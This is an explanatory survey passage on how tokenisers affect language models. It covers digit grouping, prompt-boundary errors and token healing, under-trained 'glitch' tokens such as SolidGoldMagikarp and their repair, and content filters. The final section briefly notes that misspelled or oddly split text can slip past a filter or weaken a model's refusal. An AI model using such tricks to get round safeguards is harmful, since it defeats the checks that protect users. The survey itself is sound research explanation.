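In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) compared grouping digits from the left and from the right on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which group from the left by default. They could not change OpenAI's tokeniser, so they added separators such as commas (8,492,079,913) to make it group digits from the right. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) reports that accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. The commas also changed the text, which might have helped in other ways. Zheng and colleagues ruled this out for Llama 3.1 8B by regrouping the digits without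 adding anything, which nearly doubled its accuracy.

Some developers have since built the change into their tokenisers. The tokeniser in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cuts 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, so that a three-digit token always stands for a number of units, thousands, millions and so on. The first version of the rule was unexpectedly slow on documents with very long runs of digits, because the program that searched for cutting points tried so many possibilities that one text could take minutes. The developers replaced it with a three-stage procedure that first limits each run to 510 digits.

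Cutting numbers from the right is not always better for a model trained on numbers cut from the left. *IGC* (2025) describes a calculator module inside Llama 3.1 8B that reads the digits from the model's tokens and does the calculation itself. A version that aligned numbers from the right performed much worse, and in many cases its training failed. Llama's tokeniser had already cut the numbers from the left, so which token held a given digit, such as the tens digit, depended on the number's length. The result is therefore not evidence against a tokeniser that cuts from the right in the first place.

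### How much of the answer one token must contain

Digit grouping also determines how much of an answer the model has to work out at once. To complete 347 + 231 = 578, a model with one token per digit chooses among ten digits three times, while a model with three-digit tokens chooses once among a thousand numbers. Random guessing succeeds one time in a thousand either way, but the training signal differs. If the answer given is 579, the first model gets separate feedback on each digit, while the second model's penalty doesn't show which digit was wrong.

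In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that how the tokeniser cuts the answer matters more than how it cuts the question. They trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition and varied the two separately. They wrote each number's digits in reverse order, units first, so that the model could work out each digit before it needed the next. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best saved versions of each type of model.

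| Numbers in the question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Models that answered in single digits learned the task quickly and from nearly any random start, while models that answered with a whole number often failed to learn it, however the question was split into tokens. This supports Baeumel and colleagues' argument about training. But the input clearly mattered too, because among the best versions of the models that answered with a whole number, splitting the question into digits raised accuracy by almost 14 points.

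Probes showed that the models computed only as much of the answer as the next token required. In the models that wrote one digit per token, probes of the hidden states at the equals sign, just before the answer, could recover the first digit of the result but were near chance on the other two. In the models that wrote the whole number as one token, probes could recover all three digits by the last layer.

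In ordinary digit order, a model has to look further ahead, because it can't write the "13" of 13369358395 until it knows whether 492 + 877 produces a carry. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the highest digit first, a probe could read the answer's second digit 29% of the time instead of 11% when the question was in single digits, and 69% instead of 12% when it was in whole numbers. Training never directly rewards a model for knowing that later digit in advance, so the model learns about it only as far as it helps with the current one.

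Experiments with three-digit sums in tiny models give little evidence of how large these effects are in practice, and a large model can avoid some of the difficulty by writing out intermediate steps. But the difference in training tasks complicates comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numbers and mathematics from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models' tokenisers split numbers, and 83 compared models with different digit schemes without mentioning the difference. Some of the differences those papers attribute to mathematical ability may therefore come from the tokenisers.

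## How the end of a prompt changes the continuation

The tokeniser splits a prompt into tokens before the model writes anything, so the last token always ends where the user stopped typing. If that point falls inside what would normally be one token, the model has to continue from a split that almost never appeared in training. Even a single space at the end of a prompt can spoil the answer this way. Most models read oddly split text fairly well, but they are much worse at continuing from an odd split.

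### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose a language has only two letters, a and b, which follow each other at random with equal probability. The vocabulary is a, b and ab, and the tokeniser joins every a to a b that comes right after it, so "abaab" becomes ab · a · ab. A model that learns this language perfectly ends up with these probabilities:

| Previous token | Next token a | Next token b | Next token ab |
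|---|---|---|---|
| b or ab | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| a | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the text, the letter "b" follows "a" half the time. But it never follows the token "a", because the tokeniser would have produced the token "ab" instead. If a user types "a", the model therefore always continues with another "a", which is wrong for the text even though the model's token predictions are perfect.

A real model gives b a very small probability instead of zero, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero.

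### The same thing in real prompts

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that ends with "natural language processin". Llama 3.2 1B normally receives " processing" as one token, but the tokeniser splits the unfinished word into " process" and "in". The model then gives the missing "g" a probability of only 0.2%, although hardly any other letter makes sense.

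A space at the end of a prompt causes the same problem, because most tokenisers attach a space to the word after it. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave " one" a probability of 98% and completed the proverb about the one-eyed man. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, completing the proverb required the token "one" without a space, to which the model gave a probability of 0.00005%. It wrote "ills of the world are seen" instead.

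Ending a prompt with punctuation can also cause errors in the continuation. Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design*, a guide to an open-source tool for controlling language models, gives StableLM 3B a web address cut off after "http:". The model has a token for "://", so its training data rarely had a separate colon token after "http". Only one of its five random continuations was a valid address, but all five were valid when the prompt stopped at "http".

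About 70% of StableLM's 10,000 most common tokens are also the beginning of a longer token. Ending a prompt with one of these tokens makes the longer token less likely, but the 70% figure overstates the problem because the user often doesn't want the longer token. For example, somebody who typed "the" probably didn't mean "there".

### Token healing

In English, users can mostly avoid the problem by ending a prompt after a complete word, with no space. Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), who wrote the Guidance post, proposed an automatic remedy called token healing:

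1. Tokenise the prompt.
2. Remove the last token.
3. Let the model choose the next token, but only from those that begin with the removed text.
4. Continue as usual.

In the three-token language, healing removes the token "a" and leaves a choice between "a" and "ab". They are equally likely, so "b" now follows half the time, as it should. In the proverb, healing removes a space, and the most probable token that begins with a space is " one". Healing also fixed a less visible fault in the web addresses. Without it, none of the five continuations after "http" began with an "s", because "https" has its own token. With healing, four of ten did.

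Removing one token is sometimes not enough. GPT-2's tokeniser ends "Hello, worl" with " wor" and "l". If token healing removes only the "l", the model continues from " wor", and the most probable token beginning with "l" is "l" again. The result is "worlwide". To reach " world", the program has to remove both tokens. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) describes a version that removes more tokens.

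Healing needs direct access to the model's token probabilities. Guidance's *Token healing* lists only two ways to run a model with healing, both on the user's own hardware.

### From token to byte probabilities

Healing assumes that it knows where the last token should begin. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, consider every possible starting point. Their method converts the model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, without any further training:

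1. For each position in the prompt, find the tokens that could begin there and reach the end of the prompt or run past it.
2. Tokenise the text before that position in the normal way, and discard any combination that the tokeniser would never produce.
3. Add up the probabilities of the remaining sequences. The total is P(text), the probability that a text begins with the prompt.
4. Do the same for the prompt plus each possible next byte c, and divide:

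P(c | text) = P(text + c) / P(text)

In the three-token language, the prompt "a" could be the token a or the beginning of the token ab. Each has a probability of 25%, so P(a) is 50%. Only the token ab can begin a text with "ab", so P(ab) is 25%. Dividing P(ab) by P(a) gives 50%, the true frequency of b after a.

Phan and colleagues use "yummy" to show a continuation that healing misses. Their example tokeniser splits the word into "yum" and "my". Healing removes "my" and then allows only tokens that begin with those letters, which are "my" and "myu". This rules out "yum", "m", "yum", which is how the tokeniser would split "yummyum".

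The method counts only canonical segmentations at each step, because summing over all segmentations is intractable. It is therefore exact only for a model that never produces non-canonical segmentations, though real models rarely produce them.

Phan and colleagues tested the conversion by having CodeLlama 7B fill gaps in Python programs. In the format where the prompt runs straight into the gap, the conversion raised the share of programs that worked from 45.0% to 63.9% when the model made one attempt. Healing alone reached 62.7%, so an approximate fix to the boundary was enough for nearly all the gain.

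Generating text byte by byte is slower and uses more memory, because the model takes several steps for each token and the program has to keep track of many possible sequences. But it allows models with different vocabularies to be combined, because all of them now predict bytes. Averaging the predictions of two code models solved 42.1% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test, compared with 38.4% for the better model alone.

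### A cheaper exact method

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, use a property of BPE to reduce the computation needed. A sequence of tokens is canonical if every neighbouring pair is canonical, so a program can check each pair separately and discard non-canonical sequences early. Almost all the remaining sequences begin with the same tokens and differ only in the last few. Their program, ByteSampler, arranges these sequences as a tree with one long trunk and a few short branches.

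ByteSampler then picks a branch according to its probability, and the model continues with ordinary tokens. ByteSampler needs to pick a branch only once, at the end of the prompt, unless the user wants byte probabilities throughout. The pair rule doesn't hold for Unigram or WordPiece, so the method works only with BPE.

For random 100-character passages, the model had to process this many tokens on average:

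| Method | Tokens |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 23.5 |
| ByteSampler | 24.2 |
| Phan and colleagues, reusing earlier calculations | 25.6 |
| Phan and colleagues, without reuse | 73.0 |

Vieira and colleagues described a method that also keeps the non-canonical sequences. It would need about 2 × 10^30 tokens to run in full, so they use an approximation that follows only the most probable sequences.

Hayase and colleagues also cut documents at random points and checked how often each method correctly predicted the next character. They used OLMo 2 1B for English and Qwen 3 1.7B for Chinese. "Extra" is the average number of additional tokens the model had to process.

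| Method | English | Extra | Chinese | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.5% | 0 | 32.8% | 0 |
| Token healing | 71.6% | 0.43 | 49.2% | 1.82 |
| Backing up two tokens | 76.3% | 0.53 | 49.6% | 2.98 |
| Backing up four tokens | 75.4% | 1.08 | 49.0% | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 1.72 | 52.7% | 1.60 |

Backing up four tokens was slightly worse than backing up two. Hayase and colleagues suspect that when the model backs up four, it often rewrites the end of the prompt in non-canonical tokens, which partly restores the problem. The test makes the untreated model look worse than it would in ordinary use, since most random cuts in English fall inside a word and most real prompts don't end inside one.

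### Code and languages without spaces

Code editors request suggestions while programmers type, so a prompt can end in the middle of a word. Sweep's *Teaching LLMs to spell with token healing* describes a developer who has typed "Nod" and wants an "e" next. Sweep's model suggested a colon instead, and the company added token healing to its product. Jacob's *Character Prefix Conditioning* describes the same problem at Cursor, another maker of coding tools.

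Xu and colleagues looked for prompts that end at a sensible place but still split a token. In Chinese, 是一个 ("is a") can be one token, so a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") stops inside it. German compounds have a similar problem. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) is made up of "Ei" and "gelb", but one tokeniser splits it into "E", "igel" and "b". In code, the "():" at the end of "def main():" is often a single token. The table shows how many word boundaries, or ends of punctuation marks in Python, fall inside a token.

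| Tokeniser | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 25.1% |

To measure the damage, they asked models to repeat a text and supplied the beginning of the repetition, up to one of these points. These are the results for Qwen 3 32B:

| End of the prompt | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
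| Inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Moved back to the start of that token | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned its tokeniser's patterns more thoroughly, so it assigns a lower probability to the missing piece coming next. If so, this problem differs from most of the earlier ones, which were less severe in larger models.

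Every prompt in the test was designed to end inside a token, so the figures measure how bad the failure is, not how often it happens. Some of the errors were harmless, such as writing 于 instead of 在, which both mean "in". The drop in accuracy was smaller but still large when Xu and colleagues used translation, where several answers can be right. Qwen's accuracy in Chinese was 51.0% when prompts ended at a token boundary and 16.0% when they ended inside a token.

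### Multiple-choice tests

The space before an answer can also change a model's results on multiple-choice tests. Many of these tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. The tester can put the space in the prompt and score "A", or leave it out and score " A", which is a different token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 models and found that published studies use both.

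Every model was more accurate on the MMLU exam questions when the answer letter was scored together with the space before it, usually by less than 2.5 points. The change also altered which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% when the space was scored with the letter. The largest difference was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on another test, HellaSwag.

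A check with numbered answers supports the explanation. Llama 3.1's tokeniser always separates a space from a digit, so both methods score the same token and gave identical results. The difference between the methods was also not significant when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before it answered.

Testers now have clearer conventions. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard, puts a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the letter is the same token there and in the answer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes a widely used testing program that includes the space before the answer in the text it scores.

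### Why chatbot users rarely notice

A chat program puts special tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. No ordinary token can span them, so the reply always starts at a clean boundary, even if the message ends in a space or half a word. The problem can return if a developer writes the first few words of the reply and lets the model finish it.

Spaces also help keep English prompts from ending inside a token, because tokens in most vocabularies can't cross them. "Superword" tokenisers allow tokens that do. With a token for "of the", a prompt that ends in "of" would stop inside a token, as the Chinese prompts do.

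### What a place in the vocabulary is worth

Correcting the end of the prompt doesn't change what the model has learned, and that depends partly on which words have their own token. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how much more probable a word becomes if it is a single token. (Phan and colleagues use "tokenisation bias" for the prompt problem, which is a separate matter.)

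Words inside the vocabulary are more common than words outside it, so simply comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of tokenisation. Lesci and colleagues instead compared pieces on either side of the vocabulary limit, a method economists call regression discontinuity. BPE adds pieces in order and stops at an arbitrary number, such as 32,000. The last piece to get in and the first to miss out are almost equally frequent, but the model receives one as a single token and the other as two. The researchers continued merging past the limit to find the pieces that had just missed it, then plotted the average log-probability of about 5,000 pieces around the limit and measured the jump at that point.

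In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the limit and −10.60 just outside, a difference of 2.88 nats, so the same letters were 17 to 18 times more probable when they formed one token. At 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

A perfect model would show no difference. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability would show a gap of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats, because a single token has a probability of 1/32,000 and a pair has 1/32,000². Training soon removed most of this gap in the smallest model, but the gap then slowly grew again as the model improved.

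The size of the effect in current models is unclear. The models tested were all small and trained on English, and the effect shrank between 57 and 340 million parameters but hardly changed between 340 and 850 million. The estimate also applies to pieces near the limit, which are rarer than most of the vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the effect could make models less likely to write in languages whose words take many tokens, but they did not test this.

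## Tokens the model hardly met in training

A word with its own token is usually more probable than the same word in two pieces, but only if that token appeared often enough in training. Developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, which they may have filtered more strictly. A string that was frequent in the first collection can therefore get its own token but hardly appear in the second. Researchers call such a token an "under-trained token", or a "glitch token" because it can make a model behave strangely.

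When a token never appears in the training text, its embedding keeps its random starting values or shrinks. It shrinks if the developers use weight decay, which multiplies the parameters by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. After n steps with a decay of d, the embedding is

e(n) = (1 − d)ⁿ · e(0)

If d is 0.00003, for example, 100,000 steps leave about 5% of the original length. In both cases the embedding contains no information about the string's meaning or spelling. The tokeniser still produces the token whenever somebody types the string, because its rules don't depend on the model's training.

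### SolidGoldMagikarp

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models fail in a previously undocumented way. Some prompts with these tokens led the model to insult Watkins. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they explain that they were clustering tokens by their embeddings when they noticed the same odd strings near the centres of the clusters. These strings were also the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, presumably because training had hardly changed their embeddings.

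A reader commenting on the original post traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards together. Some of the strings were usernames on a list of its most active members. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives the example of " davidjl", which probably comes from davidjl123, a member with 163,477 posts there. A name that occurs so often can easily get its own token. OpenAI probably then left the counting pages out of the model's training text, which would have given the model almost no chance to learn what the token stood for.

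By February 14, 2023, ChatGPT no longer showed the problem, though Rumbelow and Watkins could still produce very strange behaviour in other OpenAI models. GPT-4, released a month later, had a new vocabulary that still contained " davidjl". When users asked it to repeat the name, it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, about "TheNitrome", and it began to write about curry. When they asked about "The Nitrome", with a space, it correctly described a game studio. The tokeniser had turned "TheNitrome" into a single token that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Adding the space split the studio's name into "Nit" and "rome", which also occur in other words. Splitting a word into more tokens usually makes it harder for a model to recognise, but here it helped because the model had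 learned the pieces and not the whole.

### Finding them in the embeddings

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic search that works on open models with BPE tokenisers:

1. Set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce and tokens that hold only part of a character.
2. Use the embeddings to rank the remaining tokens, and keep the 2% that look least trained.
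3. Prompt the model to repeat each of these candidates. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

The ranking depends on the model's design. Many models have one table for incoming tokens and another for calculating output scores. For these models, the ranking uses the length of each token's embedding in the input table, which is small if weight decay has been shrinking it throughout training.

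Other models use one table for both purposes, and every training step then changes all of it, because the penalty lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next. In its simplest form, a step changes the row w(i) of such a token to

w(i) − η · p(i) · h

where h is the hidden state, p(i) is the probability the model gave the token and η is the step size. A token that is never the correct answer gets only pushes of this kind, so all untrained tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo find that direction by averaging the rows of tokens they know to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later. With u as the average, the measure is

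distance(i) = 1 − cos(w(i), u)

and the tokens with the smallest distances are the candidates.

The repetition test is strict. One of its three prompts repeats the token about twenty times before the model has to produce it again, and by then almost any ordinary token would be very probable.

Land and Bartolo checked their method on OLMo 1.7 7B, whose developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. All the embedding measures followed these counts closely, even for common tokens. They also ran the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 under-trained tokens. Testing only the 2% of tokens with the smallest input embeddings found 175 of them.

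The table shows some of the 2024 results.

| Model | Origin of the vocabulary | Vocabulary size | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | own | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | own | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | own | 256,000 | 3,161 |
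| Gemma 7B | own | 256,000 | 800 |
| Command R+ 104B | own | 255,029 | 75 |

The first four rows support the explanation that the tokeniser's training text did not match the model's. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same text for both, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo has nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and 178 failed. GPT-J likewise has three times as many failed tokens as GPT-2 XL, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which passed the test in GPT-2.

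But a mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 2B has four times as many under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B, and the two models share a vocabulary. Some counts are also too low. In Qwen 1.5 32B, 83% of the candidates failed, so there were probably many more under-trained tokens beyond the 2% limit.

### Unreachable tokens, partial characters and leftovers

Some tokens are under-trained because the tokeniser never produces them. To find these, Land and Bartolo turn each token t into text and tokenise the text again. The token is unreachable if

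Encode(Decode(t)) ≠ t

StableLM 2 uses GPT-4's vocabulary but splits numbers into single digits, which makes all the tokens for longer numbers unreachable. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that are also unreachable. Such tokens do little harm, because no user can trigger them by typing. They waste some space, but at 2,000 numbers per embedding, a thousand of them take up only 2 million parameters in a model with billions.

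Tokens that hold part of a character need separate treatment because they cannot be decoded into text on their own. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a vocabulary with a token for every byte has thirteen tokens that valid text cannot produce. Other tokens are intermediate results of merging and hold two or three bytes, such as the first two bytes of an Amharic letter. If BPE later merges the complete character, the tokeniser rarely outputs the partial token.

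BPE's intermediate merges can leave behind readable tokens, such as "TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary. BPE had to build this token to reach "TheNitromeFan", another username in the vocabulary. When the full name appears in a text, the tokeniser uses the longer token, so the shorter one hardly ever appears in the model's input. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model, has an under-trained token for the last four characters of 早稲田大学 (Waseda University), and Llama 2 has one for "gepublic", from the Dutch word "gepubliceerd" ("published").

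Unlike an unreachable token, a leftover can appear when somebody misspells the longer word or writes about something whose name contains the piece, like the game studio.

Pre-tokenisation can make the problem worse. GPT-4's rules let a punctuation mark join the word after it, which led to tokens such as "$PostalCodesNL". If the same letters follow a space instead of a dollar sign, the tokeniser splits them differently, so the token appears even less often in training.

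### What a vocabulary reveals about its training text

Companies rarely publish their training text, but an odd token is evidence that its string was frequent in the text used to train the tokeniser. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of code models, published that text, so researchers could check where such tokens came from. Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens to one document that repeats filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be. Some Swiss German tokens came from a single file of solutions to a word game. One document can therefore add a token to the vocabulary if it repeats a string often enough. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much each document can add to the count of a token pair.

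The vocabulary of Yi 9B, a Chinese and English model, contains the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by n, so the developers' software probably removed the backslash and left the n attached to the next word.

Failures can also reveal how models are related. Mistral's "medium" model, which the company offered only as a service, couldn't repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2. This fitted with other signs that Mistral had built it from Llama 2 70B.

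Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models to investigate GPT-5, which is closed. Anyone can download the parameters of the gpt-oss models, which have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, this vocabulary is GPT-4o's with added tokens for formatting conversations. GPT-5 also uses the GPT-4o vocabulary, so Finke could look for suspicious tokens in gpt-oss and try them on GPT-5.

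About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, most of them harmless. They were reserved placeholders, thirteen single bytes (eleven of which UTF-8 never uses) and one five-byte token, BE B3 E9 97 A8. The last three bytes are 门 ("gate") in UTF-8. Finke suggests that the first two are 境 ("border") in GBK, an older Chinese encoding, which would mean the tokeniser's training text mixed the two encodings.

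The tokens that caused trouble had unusually long embeddings instead, so Land and Bartolo's length measure would have missed them. Many were advertising phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, and others were words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Finke doesn't have a full explanation for the long embeddings. A commenter on the post warns that an embedding's length depends on several things, including how the developers applied weight decay.

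Finke then asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. The OpenAI models translated some phrases correctly, including one that advertises free adult videos, but not others. A model that receives a whole phrase as one number can learn its meaning only from training. A correct translation is therefore good evidence that the phrase occurred in the model's own training text, while a wrong one suggests that the phrase was common only in the text used to train the tokeniser.

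Finke concludes that OpenAI trained these models on phrases from adult websites, though not necessarily on the websites themselves. The models did better on phrases with more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub (a correlation of 0.448). Some files on GitHub are spam, and others list terms for content filters to block. The phrases could have come from such lists, or the ones the models did better on could simply be more common everywhere.

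### Do current models still have them?

Under-trained tokens have continued to appear as vocabularies have changed. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the strings that Land and Bartolo tested, and GPT-4o's new vocabulary introduced more under-trained tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes tests in which DeepSeek's models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

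GPT-5 failed a similar test later that year. Finke asked it to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so the model may have learned roughly what the token means without learning how to write it. GPT-5.6 Sol still used this vocabulary in July 2026.

The most recent counts come from Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, published in October. They asked ten open models to repeat and spell every token in the vocabulary and to count its characters. A token that failed any of the three tests was classed as a glitch token.

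| Model | Failed any test | Failed repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.9% | 6.8% |

These figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, when Land and Bartolo found that under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. Models often misspell or miscount words they know well, so some ordinary tokens also fail the spelling and counting tests. Even the repetition test is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. It requires an exact match, and they noticed that models often drop a leading space even from normal tokens. It also includes tokens that contain partial characters. Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, about 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

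In 2024, Li and colleagues used the same three tests and found 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models. Their examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled, and an insult that GPT-4 refused to repeat. They report that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the text in three popular collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. Tokens that common are unlikely to be under-trained.

There is hardly any evidence on under-trained tokens in the leading commercial models of late 2026. Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about GPT-6 repeating itself endlessly, but models can get stuck in a loop for many reasons. They also cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post about Claude Opus 5. In the post, a user writes "see the below" and a dash with nothing after it, and the model seems to treat the prompt as unfinished and continues it, as a base model would. This behaviour doesn't involve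 an under-trained token.

### Repairs and what they cost

One way to repair a faulty token is to delete the merge that creates it, so that the tokeniser produces its parts instead. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen 3.8 27B, it fixed about 12,000 tokens but broke about 14,000 others, because BPE builds some good tokens from faulty ones. For example, after they deleted the merge for "rastructure", the tokeniser could no longer build "Infrastructure". It split the word into three tokens, and the model failed the tests on it.

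The GlitchPatch method leaves the vocabulary unchanged and replaces token numbers just before they reach the model. For each faulty token, a program looks for other ways to split its text using only tokens that passed the tests. It tries up to eight of these on the model and saves the best one if it passes further checks. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, although it correctly described an icon library when the name was written "fort awesome". With GlitchPatch, the model gave the right answer without the added space.

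Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three earlier methods that change the model itself. The share of tokens fixed is an average over ten models, and the last column is a total.

| Method | What it changes | Tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | the model's internal values as it runs | 24.6% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | the embeddings of faulty tokens | 58.4% | 182 |
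| GlitchCleaner | adds a small trained component | 70.7% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | the token numbers in the prompt | 85.1% | 0 |

GlitchPatch replaces only faulty tokens, so it cannot break normal ones. Preparing the replacements took 20 minutes to about two hours on eight A100 processors, while the other methods took 48 minutes to 22.5 hours to prepare. The replacements slowed the models by less than 0.1% on average. GlitchEdit did not slow the models at all, but the slowest method slowed them by as much as 10%.

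The 85.1% probably overstates how well GlitchPatch works, because the program chose its replacements using the same kinds of test, worded differently, that later measured its success. On more practical tasks, such as copying a text or completing a name in a program, average accuracy on prompts with faulty tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. About 5% of the faulty tokens in Qwen 3.8 27B had no alternative segmentation. Developers must also prepare the replacements again whenever they change the model.

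Splitting every faulty token into single characters is simpler, but it fixed only 48 to 54% of them in the three models tested, so how a token is split evidently matters.

Preventing under-trained tokens before training takes less work than dealing with them afterwards. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokeniser from text that resembles the model's training text and cleaning both in the same way. Developers can then check the vocabulary for unreachable tokens without a model, and look for under-trained ones after a small trial run.

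## Filters and safety training

Companies often check messages to a chatbot with a filter, such as a keyword rule that compares characters or a classifier, a model trained to sort texts into groups such as "harmful" and "harmless". A classifier has its own tokeniser, which may split a message differently from the chatbot's. A person reading the message sees only letters on a screen. The rule, the classifier, the chatbot and the person can therefore differ in what they recognise in the message.

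### A mail sorter looking for refunds

Suppose a shop sorts its mail with a rule that looks for the letters "refund", or the Spanish "devolución", anywhere in the text. One version of the rule compares characters exactly, and the other converts everything to lower case first.

| Text in the mail | Exact rule | Lower-case rule | Customer wants a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want a refund | match | match | yes |
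| Refund, please | no match | match | yes |
| I want a refudn | no match | no match | yes |
| Quiero una devolucion | no match | no match | yes |
| I want my money back | no match | no match | yes |
| Our account is prefunded | match | match | no |
| It was non-refundable, which is fine | match | match | no |

The exact rule finds one of the five requests and the lower-case rule finds two. Each also raises two false alarms. A rule that matches only whole words would avoid those, but it would miss "refunds" and "refunded". A rule that allows one wrong letter or two swapped letters would catch "refudn" but would also flag "defund".

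Normalising to NFC lets a correctly spelt "devolución" match however the ó is encoded, but it can't supply a missing accent. To match "devolucion", the program has to ignore accents, which can make it treat different words as the same.

A filter and a chatbot can both learn that "refudn" means "refund", but one may learn it better than the other. In TokSuite, larger models coped better with typing errors. Developers often keep filters small to save money, so the chatbot may understand a misspelled message that the filter does not. For similar reasons, text rewritten or split in an unusual way can escape a filter or weaken a model's refusal.

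Two rates describe a filter's errors:

miss rate = wanted messages not flagged / all wanted messages

false-alarm rate = other messages flagged / all other messages

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most of the messages a filter flags can be false alarms if the messages it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails are refund requests, and the filter misses 10% of the requests and wrongly flags 5% of the other emails. It flags 90 requests and 495 other emails, so only about 15% of the flagged emails are refund requests.

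### Dialects and less-served languages

False alarms affect some writers more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites earlier work in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. The training labels were part of the problem. People who knew a tweet's probable dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

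*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a similar pattern in programs that detect emotions. One of them, SpanEmo, had a false-alarm rate of 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many.

Sabadin and colleagues also ran their own test of five open systems in eleven languages. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes child-safety detection software, but they did not test its products. One set of test sentences was harmless but resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to object to it. The other set was hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The table shows four of the systems' false alarms on the first set and misses on the second. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are "guard models", language models trained to judge whether a text is safe.

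| System | English: false alarms / misses | Arabic: false alarms / misses | Hindi in Latin letters: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
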